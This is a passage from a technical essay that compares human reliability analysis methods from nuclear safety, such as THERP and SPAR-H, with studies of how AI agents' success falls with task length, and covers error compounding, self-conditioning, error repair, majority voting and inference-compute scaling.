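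Nguyen and Fithian separated length from difficulty statistically. They gave each model an ability α and each task a difficulty θ, and estimated both from the pattern of successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − βθ

Here p is again the probability of success. They assumed that θ depends on task length through a flexible curve and also varies between families of tasks and between individual tasks. METR's method corresponds to assuming that this curve is a straight line in the logarithm of length. The flexible version predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight-line version.

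Task difficulty rose roughly with the logarithm of task length over most of the range, but hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's half-hour tasks may simply not be much harder for agents than its two-minute ones. This explanation is simpler than the hazard-rate one, in which agents are unusually unlikely to fail between the second minute and the thirtieth.

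The study doesn't show what makes a long task difficult, because its difficulty scores come from the agents' own results. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty could rise faster or slower with length beyond the current tasks. They also cite studies of other kinds of work, including understanding videos, in which the time a task takes humans was a poor predictor of whether an AI would succeed.

Even within software, task length depends on who does the work. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than expected from the maintainers' times. A job that takes a maintainer 30 minutes could therefore count as several hours on METR's scale, so using the maintainer's time would overestimate the agent's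 chance of success.

Kwa and colleagues also rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent is working. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length. More recently, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from data inside OpenAI and Google that METR's horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can accomplish. Messiness may help explain such a gap, because if real work is messier than METR's tasks, agents could do as well as METR reports on those tasks and much worse on real ones of the same length.

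In SPAR-H terms, task length in these studies looks more like the complexity factor than like available time, because the agents fail even with ample resources. To measure the effect of length alone, researchers would have to keep every step equally difficult and change only the number of steps.

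## Whether errors compound at a fixed rate per step

If an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is p^n. It completes 100 steps 37% of the time if p is 99%, and 90% of the time if p is 99.9%.

If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing the whole task falls to s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For s = 50%, this is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so an agent that makes a tenth as many errors can handle tasks about ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that small gains in step accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish, even if those gains look unimpressive on short benchmarks.

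The formula is the exponential curve that Ord fitted to METR's data, with steps in place of minutes. It rests on four premises:

1. The task needs every step.
2. Every step is equally hard.
3. Errors are independent, so a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at the next.
4. The agent never repairs an error.

One long success does not refute the formula. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a model computing an MD5 hash, a digital fingerprint of data, through 196 dependent tool calls, and presents this as evidence against a "p^n wall". But under the formula, an agent with 99% accuracy per step would complete 196 steps 14% of the time, and one with 99.9% accuracy would do so 82% of the time. Testing the premises takes many runs with step difficulty held fixed.

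### An experiment that changes only the length

Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which the prompt supplies both the plan and the knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter words with integers between −99 and 99. Every turn requires the same work. The model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total.

Seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, answered without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, which corresponds to an average accuracy of at most 95.5% per turn. At a constant 99% per turn, half of its runs would have contained a mistake only by turn 69.

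First-turn accuracy is a poor guide to later performance partly because small error rates are hard to detect. The researchers used 100 runs per model, and a model with 99% accuracy would get all 100 first turns right more than a third of the time. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones with the same near-perfect first-turn accuracy.

When Sinha and colleagues asked models only to look up numbers, or only to add two numbers, the models stayed almost perfect over long runs. They slowly got worse when they had to add given numbers to a running total, and did worse still when they also had to look the numbers up. The models seem to have difficulty keeping track of the total while doing something else, so an analyst who measured each operation separately would overestimate p.

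How the steps are grouped also matters. In Ord's constant-hazard model, an hour of work carries the same risk whether it is one 60-minute task or six 10-minute ones. Sinha and colleagues kept the total number of additions fixed and varied how many words the model received per turn. No grouping was best for both Qwen3-32B, which did worse with many simple turns, and Gemma3-12B, which did worst with a moderate number of words per turn.

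### What an error does to later steps

The models' accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. The decline could come from the growing length of the conversation or from the model's own earlier mistakes.

To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a set in which a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone reduces their accuracy somewhat. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell further. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the earlier answers were correct, but they too got worse when some were wrong. The researchers call this effect of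 earlier errors self-conditioning. They suggest it arises because language models learn to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, including its mistakes.

Self-conditioning can't explain the first error in a run, because the history contains no errors before it. If one error ruins the task, the chance of success depends only on the model's accuracy with a clean history. The effect matters when a task can still succeed after some errors. Suppose a 100-step task allows one error but not two. With independent errors at 1% per step, the model succeeds 74% of the time. If the first error raises the rate to 5% for all later steps, it succeeds only 46% of the time. The chance of a run with no errors is 37% in both cases.

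Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in this experiment. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all correct. The researchers offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task instead of continuing the text, and the software deletes earlier reasoning traces, so the model works on each turn afresh. In the traces the researchers inspected, the models did not refer to their previous answers.

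Other remedies helped less. Telling models to recheck their earlier total at every turn helped the Gemma3 models at first, but accuracy collapsed once the checking filled their context windows. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing from rechecking and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while doing it. Showing a Gemma3 model only the most recent turns worked better. This suits a running total, because the model needs only the last value, but not a task that depends on information from much earlier turns.

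Reasoning also let models do far more within one turn. Even very large models could not reliably add more than about six numbers at once without it. When models reasoned first, GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers at 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the p^n formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. Only the final sum was scored, so the model may have made more errors and fixed them along the way.

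In other settings, seeing errors can still make reasoning models less accurate. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check these before solving it themselves. On 13 competition problems, one wrong solution lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 87.5% to 81.7%, and that of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, from 51.9% to 18.8%. Most of the open models did substantially worse even when told outright that the solution was wrong. In a number puzzle, the models' new attempts resembled the wrong solutions in structure.

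Sinha and colleagues showed models bare answers from earlier turns, which a reasoning model can ignore, whereas Cheng and colleagues showed them worked solutions to the problem at hand, mostly written by other models. An agent debugging a program is closer to the second situation, since its failed attempts at the same bug stay in its context. It may also be unable to ignore an error that has changed a file. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (*AgentRewind*, 2026) point out that early errors spread through the agent's context and its environment, and that later actions may not undo them.

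Errors can also share a cause. According to *FoE* (2026), a wrong value or assumption in a reasoning trace produces further errors when the model reuses it, and correcting one of these later errors does little while the original remains. An analyst who counted every error as an independent failure would overestimate how often new errors arise and underestimate how many further errors each one causes.

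Realistic agent runs show a similar pattern, although its cause is harder to establish. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs on three agent benchmarks, looking for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They judged that about 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, depending on the benchmark. An agent that cannot do a particular step would also fail at it repeatedly, so these shares may include failures with a different cause.

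### When a few steps are much harder than the rest

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, measured how errors were distributed across the moves of two puzzles. They gave each model the solution strategy and the current position, and asked for one move at a time. One puzzle was Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs. With up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini made errors on at most 8% of attempts at any one move.

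The other puzzle, Checkers Jumping, has n red and n blue pieces that must swap sides along a row. With 13 pieces a side, the solution takes 195 moves. Most moves had an error rate near zero, but o4-mini got a few wrong more than half the time. Its usual mistake was to leave out a piece when writing out a long run of the same colour. The hard moves differed from model to model, so an analyst could not find them by studying the puzzle alone.

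An average hides this. Suppose the average accuracy over 100 steps is 99%:

| How the errors are spread | Chance of completing all 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Every step has 99% accuracy | 37% |
| Two steps have 50% accuracy, the rest are perfect | 25% |
| One step always fails, the rest are perfect | 0% |

For a given average accuracy per step, a task is most likely to succeed when all its steps are equally hard, so p^n with the average accuracy overestimates the chance of success for any single task with uneven steps. Uneven steps also change the shape of the curve. In the second row, success stays at 100% until the first hard step, halves there, and then stays level until the next hard step. Making the other 98 steps easier would not improve the success rate, because they never fail.

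Asking again doesn't necessarily help, because a model may give the same wrong answer each time. When Pushkin and Abbé had o4-mini vote on each move, it solved the puzzle in 16% of runs with 12 pieces a side and in none with 13. Starting a few moves before the hard move worked better. With 15 pieces a side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right half the time when it started from that position, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two or three moves earlier. Pushkin and Abbé used this finding to design a method in which the model plans several moves ahead whenever its votes disagree, and o4-mini then solved 76% of the 13-piece puzzles. So the accuracy of a step depends on what the model has just written, and correct steps can make later ones more likely to be correct, while errors can make them less likely to be.

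### How often agents repair their mistakes

The running-total experiment provides little evidence about repair, because the model gets no signal that a total is wrong. Many real tasks do provide signals, such as an error message from a program or a screenshot that shows text in the wrong box. These resemble the cues that IDHEAS-ECA requires before an analyst may credit a crew with recovery.

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 runs by agents that used desktop applications and websites. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every mark. The agents repaired 725 of the 1,403 errors without outside help. They repaired 54.8% of errors in the desktop runs and 32.8% in the web runs, where the records had no screenshots and the annotators may have missed some repairs. On desktop tasks in which all the models made errors, Claude Sonnet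 4.5 repaired 64.4% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 43.8%.

Successful repairs took a median of two steps on the desktop and three on the web, but the slowest took 78. An agent therefore needs a larger budget than a flawless run would use. A tight limit could cause a failure by stopping the agent before it fixes a mistake.

In the same study, agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they had repaired every error, 18.0% of those in which they had repaired only some, and 20.6% of those in which they had repaired none. The similar results for partial repair and no repair suggest that one unrepaired error is often enough to make a task fail, as the p^n model assumes. But about a fifth of the runs with no repairs succeeded, so not every unrepaired error causes failure. The comparison doesn't show how much the repairs themselves helped, because agents probably repair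 more errors on easier tasks.

Repair rates can be much lower. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra judge the runs of Qwen3-8B, a small model, on two tool-use benchmarks. The model made errors in 19.5% of its steps and later repaired 18.7% of those steps. It repaired every error in only 14.2% of the runs that contained one. The two studies also count errors differently, since Duan and colleagues treat a series of failed attempts followed by a repair as one error, while Li and Cai count each erroneous step.

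To see what repair does to the curve, let e be the chance of an error at each step and r the chance that the agent fully repairs it. The chance of completing n steps without a lasting error is

(1 − e(1 − r))^n

With an error rate of 1% per step, this gives:

| Chance of repair | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37% | 69 |
| 19% | 44% | 85 |
| 33% | 51% | 103 |
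| 55% | 64% | 154 |
| 90% | 90% | 693 |

The middle three rows use roughly the repair rates from the two studies. Repairing 90% of errors has the same effect as cutting the error rate to a tenth.

If agents repair a constant share of their errors, their success rate still falls exponentially with task length, but more slowly. This weakens Ord's inference that a constant hazard rate suggests poor recovery from mistakes, since agents that repair 90% of their errors would also have a constant hazard rate, only a lower one. The decline is no longer exponential if the chance of repair rises or falls during a run.

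Some evidence suggests that repair gets easier as a run goes on, and some suggests that it gets harder. Duan and colleagues found that after an agent had repaired one error, it repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of errors of other types. They suggest that agents reuse what worked. Another explanation is that some types of error are easy to repair, so an agent that has fixed one will usually fix the next. However, *AgentProcessBench* (2026) reports that language models reviewing agents' runs were worse at finding the first error in the longest quarter of the runs. If agents have the same trouble with their own records, repair gets harder as a run goes on.

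Even a successful correction may not last. In an experiment from *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a model had to keep a counter while irrelevant text preceded every message. In 15 runs where the counter had gone wrong, the researchers reminded the model once of the correct value. In eight runs, it then counted correctly for five steps, but four of those runs later went wrong again. In five others, the model continued from its own wrong value. The model made no errors when it was reminded at every step. Some of the benefit may have come from the wording of the reminder, which the neutral text in the comparison did not match.

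A better model doesn't necessarily correct a larger share of its errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, cites a comparison in which GPT-3.5 solved 66% of problems and corrected 26.8% of its errors, while the strongest model solved 94% and corrected only 16.7%. The stronger model probably had mostly hard errors left. After correction, about 5% of its answers were still wrong, compared with 25% for GPT-3.5. An analyst therefore can't apply one model's correction rate to another, or assume that the rate will rise as the error rate falls.

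### Falling accuracy within a run and a declining hazard across tasks

Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy falls over the course of a run, whereas the curves fitted to METR's results have a hazard rate that declines with task length. Both can be true, because the first finding compares steps within the same task and the second compares tasks of different lengths.

Suppose half of all tasks are hard, half are easy, and one error ends a run. An agent's error rate rises steadily on both kinds of task, doubling over the first 100 steps.

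| Steps completed | Error rate on hard tasks | Error rate on easy tasks | Average error rate among surviving runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 3% | 0.3% | 0.96% |
| 100 | 4% | 0.4% | 0.63% |

The average error rate falls even though the agent's error rate rises on every task, because by step 100 about 94% of the surviving runs are on easy tasks. After roughly 140 steps, almost no runs on hard tasks are left and the average starts to rise. Pooled results can therefore show a declining hazard even when agents get worse as they work.

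The two measures also treat mistakes differently. Sinha and colleagues keep scoring a run after it has gone wrong, so in many of the later turns the model can see its own earlier errors. METR scores only the final result. A run with five repaired errors counts as a success, and a run that goes wrong early and never recovers counts as one failure, however many mistakes follow.

METR's curve can be derived without assuming a chain of steps. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes treating a task's length as a rating of its difficulty, like a chess player's rating. The Bradley–Terry model predicts the results of contests. In it, a player of strength a beats one of strength b with probability a/(a + b). If the agent's strength is its 50% horizon h and the task's strength is its length t, the agent succeeds with probability h/(h + t), which is METR's log-logistic curve with a slope β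 of 1.

For an agent with a one-hour horizon, this gives a 33% chance of completing a two-hour task, compared with 25% under the p^n model. The rating model treats the two-hour task as a single opponent, stronger than a one-hour task, rather than as two opponents in a row. If the agent instead has to complete two separate one-hour tasks with independent outcomes, both models give a 25% chance that it completes both.

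## Splitting a task into steps or rating it as a whole

The p^n formula calculates a task's failure probability from its steps, while METR's curves give a probability for the whole task based on its length. HRA also uses both approaches. In THERP, the analyst splits a response into small tasks, gives each an error probability, and combines the probabilities. A time-reliability curve, such as the one in the Human Cognitive Reliability model, gives one probability for the whole response.

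### THERP's event tree and dependence formulas

THERP's event tree has a fork for every task, with one branch for success and one for error. Where someone could still catch the error, the analyst adds another fork that leads back to the success path.

According to Boring and Blackman, the handbook gives each step in a written procedure an error probability of 0.001 if the procedure is short and 0.003 if it has more than ten steps. If nobody catches any errors, a ten-step procedure therefore goes wrong 1% of the time and a twenty-step one 5.8% of the time. Doubling the length here raises the risk almost sixfold because there are more steps and each is more error-prone.

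Now suppose an operator following a long procedure leaves a valve shut, with a probability of 0.003, and a colleague checks the valves afterwards. Working independently, the colleague would miss the shut valve 1% of the time, so the error would survive with a probability of 0.003 × 0.01 = 0.00003. But the colleague may trust the operator, or rely on the same misleading display. THERP has five levels of dependence for such cases. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, give the formulas, in which k is the probability that the second task fails if it is independent of the first:

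| Dependence | Chance the second task fails after the first has failed | With k = 0.01 | Chance the valve stays shut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.01 | 0.00003 |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 0.06 | 0.00018 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 0.15 | 0.00045 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 0.505 | 0.0015 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.003 |

Each formula is a weighted average of k and 1, where the weight on 1 is 5% for low dependence, 14.3% for moderate and 50% for high. At low dependence, even a perfect checker (k = 0) would miss 5% of errors, so the check can reduce the risk by a factor of 20 at most.

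The handbook documented no basis for these weights and recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years. Yang and Park made preliminary estimates of the weights from student operators on a simplified simulator. For eight pairs of actions, the estimates ranged from 20% to 100%, all above THERP's moderate level. Each estimate comes from only one or two trials in which both actions failed. Yang and Park also set k to 0.001, SPAR-H's nominal value for an action, although the students failed the first action of each pair in 6% to 33% of trials. If the students' independent failure rate on the second action was really 10%, the lowest estimate would drop from 20% to 11%.

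The NRC has since developed a method without fixed weights. In *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021) tell the analyst to assess how one human failure event changes the conditions for the next, for instance by leaving less time or using up staff, and then to recalculate the second probability. They note that current practice gives no credit for earlier successes. A rule for language models that also ignored earlier successes would miss an effect found by Pushkin and Abbé, whose model was more likely to get a hard move right just after it had written a few correct ones.

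### Disagreement about the unit of analysis

Analysts can only compare their estimates if they are analysing the same thing. In the 1980s, several teams took part in the Human Factors Reliability Benchmark Exercise, a European comparison of HRA methods. Nobody had specified how finely to break down each human failure event, and the teams' results varied considerably. *Aggregation of Autocalculated Human Error Probabilities from Tasks to Human Failure Events* (Boring, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2018) reports that the organisers needed three rounds to control the level of analysis well enough for a comparison.

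Dougherty (1993) pointed out in *Context and human reliability analysis* that THERP has no rule for when to stop splitting a task. An analyst can count "start the pump" as one step, or as finding the switch, turning it and checking the flow. If a task has 25 steps, each with an error probability of 0.4%, and any error makes the task fail, it fails about 10% of the time. An analyst who split each step in two but kept the 0.4% would get a failure rate of 18%. Error probabilities therefore apply only to steps of the size they were measured for.

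Dougherty was just as critical of time-reliability curves, although he had helped to develop a system of them. He objected to their holism, meaning that they reduce all of human performance to one or a few numbers, such as the time available. An analyst can use a curve without studying the task, and so learn little about what might go wrong. The estimated failure probabilities also become implausibly small once the crew has more than three to five times the time it normally needs, so analysts impose a floor such as 0.00001.

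The curves can't easily account for anticipation either. After a large leak, operators know that the first supply of cooling water will run out and they will have to switch to another. They may be ready well before the alarm, so timing them from the alarm is wrong. Dougherty concluded that neither splitting a task into steps nor using time curves was enough by itself.

His objection to holism also applies to METR's time horizons, because an agent's fitted curve gives the same success probability for every four-hour task, whatever the task involves.

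### The same event at 0.4% and at 10%

Boring and colleagues simulated an accident one procedure step at a time, but a plant's risk model requires one probability per human failure event, so they had to combine the step probabilities. In the simulated accident, a plant loses its outside power supply and then its diesel generators. The simulation calculated an error probability for each of more than fifty procedure steps and used SPAR-H's factors to adjust it to the conditions at that moment. The researchers divided the steps into two human failure events of about 25 steps each.

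For the second event, failing to start backup power, the step probabilities average 0.0041. Boring and colleagues use this average as the probability of the whole event. If all 25 steps had to succeed and no errors were corrected, the probability would instead be 1 − (1 − 0.0041)^25, or about 10%. For the first event, the average is 0.0028 and the same calculation gives about 7%.

The chain calculation assumes that every step is necessary and that nobody corrects an error. The average doesn't depend on the number of steps, so a procedure with 100 similar steps would get the same 0.4%. That figure would be right for 25 steps only if about one error in 25 led to failure, with the crew correcting the rest or the plant tolerating them. For 100 steps, it would have to be about one in 100.

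The true failure rate probably lies between the two estimates. If only five of the 25 steps are critical and the crew corrects half its errors on them, the event fails about 1% of the time. Boring and colleagues recognise that only some errors have consequences, but their simulation doesn't identify which ones and leaves out dependence between steps. They chose the average to make the result consistent with conventional estimates for whole events, and they say that real performance data might be a better standard than analysts' estimates.

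### Step error rates and whole-run success rates for agents

An agent's whole-run success rate reflects which errors matter, how often the agent repairs them and how they affect one another. An analyst who applies that rate to an untested task has to assume that the task resembles the tested ones. Step error rates can apply to a new combination of familiar steps, but the analyst then has to account for those three things separately.

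*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) distinguishes three measures for agents that use websites: the share of subgoals completed, the share of plans with every subgoal completed, and the share of tasks in which the agent did what the user asked. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks with five subgoals each and completes 45 of the 50 subgoals. It completes half of its plans if the five failures fall in different tasks, and 90% if they all fall in one. Independent failures at the same rate would give 59% on average. The subgoal rate is 90% in every case, so predicting the plan rate also requires knowing how failures cluster.

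Testing the parts separately can also give a wrong estimate of success on the whole task. Pushkin and Abbé cite earlier work on the compositionality gap, the difference between a model's success rate on a combined task and the product of its success rates on the parts. The gap did not shrink in larger models. *Imaging-101* (2026), a benchmark of scientific imaging problems for coding agents, shows that such estimates can be too high or too low. Claude Opus 4.6 solved five of the seven problems for which it had produced both a correct plan and correct program modules. It also solved three of the 22 for which both were wrong, because it sometimes fixed its work after reviewing it. If the parts alone determined the result, it would have solved all seven and none of the 22, though these numbers are small.

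Whole-run results have the opposite weakness of not showing where a run failed. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of agents on computer-security tasks, found that most of Gemini 2.5 Flash's apparent failures to reuse information came from runs in which it had never obtained the information. A step's error rate should therefore count only the runs that reached that step.

### A million steps without an error

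In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split a task into steps to do the work as well as to predict the result. Their system, MAKER, solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't produce a reasoning trace before answering.

Each call to the model covers one move. The model receives the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returns the next move and the new position. It receives no other history, so earlier mistakes in reasoning can't affect it. The system asks for the same move several times until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. It discards answers that are too long or badly formatted, since these are more often wrong.

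If each vote is right with probability p, independently of the others, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The chance of solving the whole puzzle is this number raised to the power of the number of moves:

| Required lead k | Success with p = 99% | Success with p = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 2 | Almost 0 | 35% |
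| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | Over 99.99% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so the total cost is proportional to s × ln(s). This holds only if each call covers few moves. If a call covers m moves, a vote is useful only when nearly all of them are right, which multiplies the cost by about 1/p^(m−1). At 99% accuracy per move, calls of 100 moves would cost 2.7 times as much in total as single moves, and calls of 1,000 moves about 23,000 times as much, ignoring a small saving on votes.

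Meyerson and colleagues chose a lead of three votes after estimating the error rate on a sample of moves. They also checked whether errors were independent, and found no move among 10,000 that two separate runs both got wrong. However, a sample of that size could easily miss a low level of dependence. With an error rate of one in a thousand and THERP's low level of dependence, one would expect only about half a shared error in 10,000 moves, but more than 50 in the full puzzle, compared with about one if errors were independent. In the full run, when the researchers accepted long answers and repaired bad formatting, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than independence predicts. Discarding such answers removed some of these shared errors.

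One move needed 18 votes. In the wrong answers that the researchers printed, the model had mistaken the bottom disk on a peg for the top one and made the same illegal move. The right answer eventually won, but more votes would not have helped if most of the answers had contained this misreading. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that, as the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that a shared cause makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right. If that happened on one move in 100,000, the 20-disk puzzle would contain about ten moves that more votes could not fix.

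Tower of Hanoi is already divided into moves, and the prompt supplies the strategy, so the experiment tests only whether a model can carry out a known plan. *InfiAgent* (2026) describes MAKER's applicability to open-ended research as currently limited. Meyerson and colleagues agree that planning is a separate problem. They leave open whether some important tasks can't be split this way, or can be split only in ways too hard to find.

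As a first response, they built a version that does the splitting itself. Some agents propose ways to break a problem into two simpler ones, others vote on the proposals, and the process repeats on each part. With enough votes, it solved all the test multiplications of two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. But schoolchildren learn a standard way to split up multiplication, and the model has presumably seen it many times, so the experiment provides little evidence about tasks where nobody knows the steps beforehand.

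Knowing how to split a task isn't always enough either. Pushkin and Abbé found hard moves in Checkers Jumping on which voting couldn't correct the model's errors. Because the model worked on each move in isolation, it also couldn't detect earlier mistakes. Pushkin and Abbé did not test MAKER's rule for discarding suspicious answers, but they doubt that it would catch errors the model makes confidently.

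### Choosing an approach for an agent

An analyst can reasonably use step error rates when the steps are known in advance and the agent will perform them under the same conditions in which the rates were measured. MAKER comes close to this, because each call starts afresh with the same kind of input. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) offers some support for using step error rates even when a model writes out a whole sequence of moves in one answer. On Tower of Hanoi with the method supplied, accuracy fell with length in a way that was consistent with a build-up of small random errors.

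Dividing a task among separate calls or agents makes the estimate easier but can make the results worse. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) found that separate agents tended to help when the parts of a task had few links between them, while a single agent often did better on tightly connected work. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) concludes from a theoretical model that splitting helps only if a single agent loses more accuracy as its context fills up than separate agents lose in handing work to one another. Otherwise, splitting doesn't help, however long the task.

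For an agent that makes its own plan, such as one repairing an unfamiliar program, whole-run success is the safer basis for a rating, because the steps differ from run to run and the agent may repair many of its errors. The drawback is that it can take many runs. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in a thousand runs takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, on tasks like the one it will face. Step error rates are still useful for finding what to fix, which is one of the reasons Boring and colleagues give for analysing human work step by step.

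An analyst who has both step error rates and whole-run results can use the error rates to predict whole-run success on short tasks, and compare the predictions with the results before extending them to longer tasks. Even then, the predictions can fail on tasks that are not much longer. In Checkers Jumping with 11 pieces a side, which takes 143 moves, voting on each move raised o4-mini's success rate from 14% to 76%, but the model never succeeded with 13 pieces a side.

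## How accuracy grows with reasoning budget and repeated attempts

Taking several votes on each move of a puzzle is one way to turn extra computation into accuracy. For a whole task, someone running an agent can spend extra computation on one longer run or on many separate attempts, in the hope that at least one succeeds. Only the longer run resembles giving a crew more time, in that the agent has room to explore, check its work and fix mistakes.

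### One longer run

In March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published results from computer-security tasks on which agents could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Suppose, as in an AISI example, that a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Each doubling then adds a little over 5 points, so another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

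Tasks that differ widely in how many tokens they need would produce this pattern. For example, an agent might be able to solve 80 of 100 tasks, with ten needing between 100,000 and 200,000 tokens, ten needing between 200,000 and 400,000, and so on up to 25.6 million. Each doubling of the token limit would let the agent solve ten more tasks, raising its success rate by 10 percentage points. The rate would reach 80% at 25.6 million tokens and stay there, because the agent can't solve the other 20 tasks with any budget.

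AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July, supports this explanation. For 289 security and software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed with the time a skilled human would take. The token count rose roughly in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task 60 times as long would need 18 to 60 times as many tokens. AISI's rule of thumb is steeper, with thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for an hour-long one. The relationship can probably predict token needs only to within an order of magnitude.

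The point at which the curve flattens depends on the model and the tasks. In the March tests, older models levelled off early, while newer ones kept improving, and about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six models on five benchmarks outside security. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points on FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, raising it from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points.

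Some of these plateaus occur mostly because models repeat the same answer, not because they run out of tokens. The researchers let models submit answers repeatedly, and their software ended a run when it classified three consecutive answers as equivalent. When models received no feedback, this rule ended 94% of runs on FrontierMath and all runs on HealthBench. A bigger budget could not have changed those results unless the model had tried something new, although the rule may have stopped a few runs that would have recovered.

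The curves also cannot show harm from extra tokens because of how the answers were scored. McFadyen and colleagues ran each model with a high token limit and credited its best answer at every budget from the point where it was first submitted, so a model kept the credit even if it later replaced a right answer with a wrong one. When they instead counted only the first or the last answer in runs without feedback, success rates dropped on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench. *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) also found that longer reasoning was associated with models abandoning correct answers.

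Other curves come from changing how much a model reasons instead of capping its tokens. ARC Prize, which runs a series of puzzle benchmarks, plots the same model at several reasoning levels. Scores typically level off as thinking time increases, according to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

The software around a model can change its accuracy at every reasoning budget. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes switching on compaction, which replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary when the context window fills up. The previous software dropped the oldest text instead. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored higher with compaction while using fewer output tokens. An analyst who measures a budget's effect with one version of the software can't assume it will be the same with another.

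A longer run can also waste money. AISI recommends measuring cost per success, a metric from the security company Irregular that divides the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. It is high when the budget is very small, because hardly any attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. Beyond that point, starting a new attempt may be better than continuing the old one.

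### Many separate attempts

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds, which researchers call pass@k, is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent that succeeds 10% of the time would need 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success.

In practice, p is unknown, so researchers run N attempts, count the c that succeed, and calculate the probability that k attempts picked at random from the N include at least one success. This probability is 1 − C(N − c, k)/C(N, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, three random picks include a success 53% of the time.

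In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a weak open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, attempt the software bugs in SWE-bench Lite up to 250 times each. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. With five attempts per bug, DeepSeek's model solved more than GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with one attempt using the same software, for under a third of the price.

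The improvement is large but much slower than the formula for a single task would suggest. If every bug had a 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, ten attempts would have solved 82% of them and 250 would have solved practically all of them, but the model still failed on 44% after 250 attempts.

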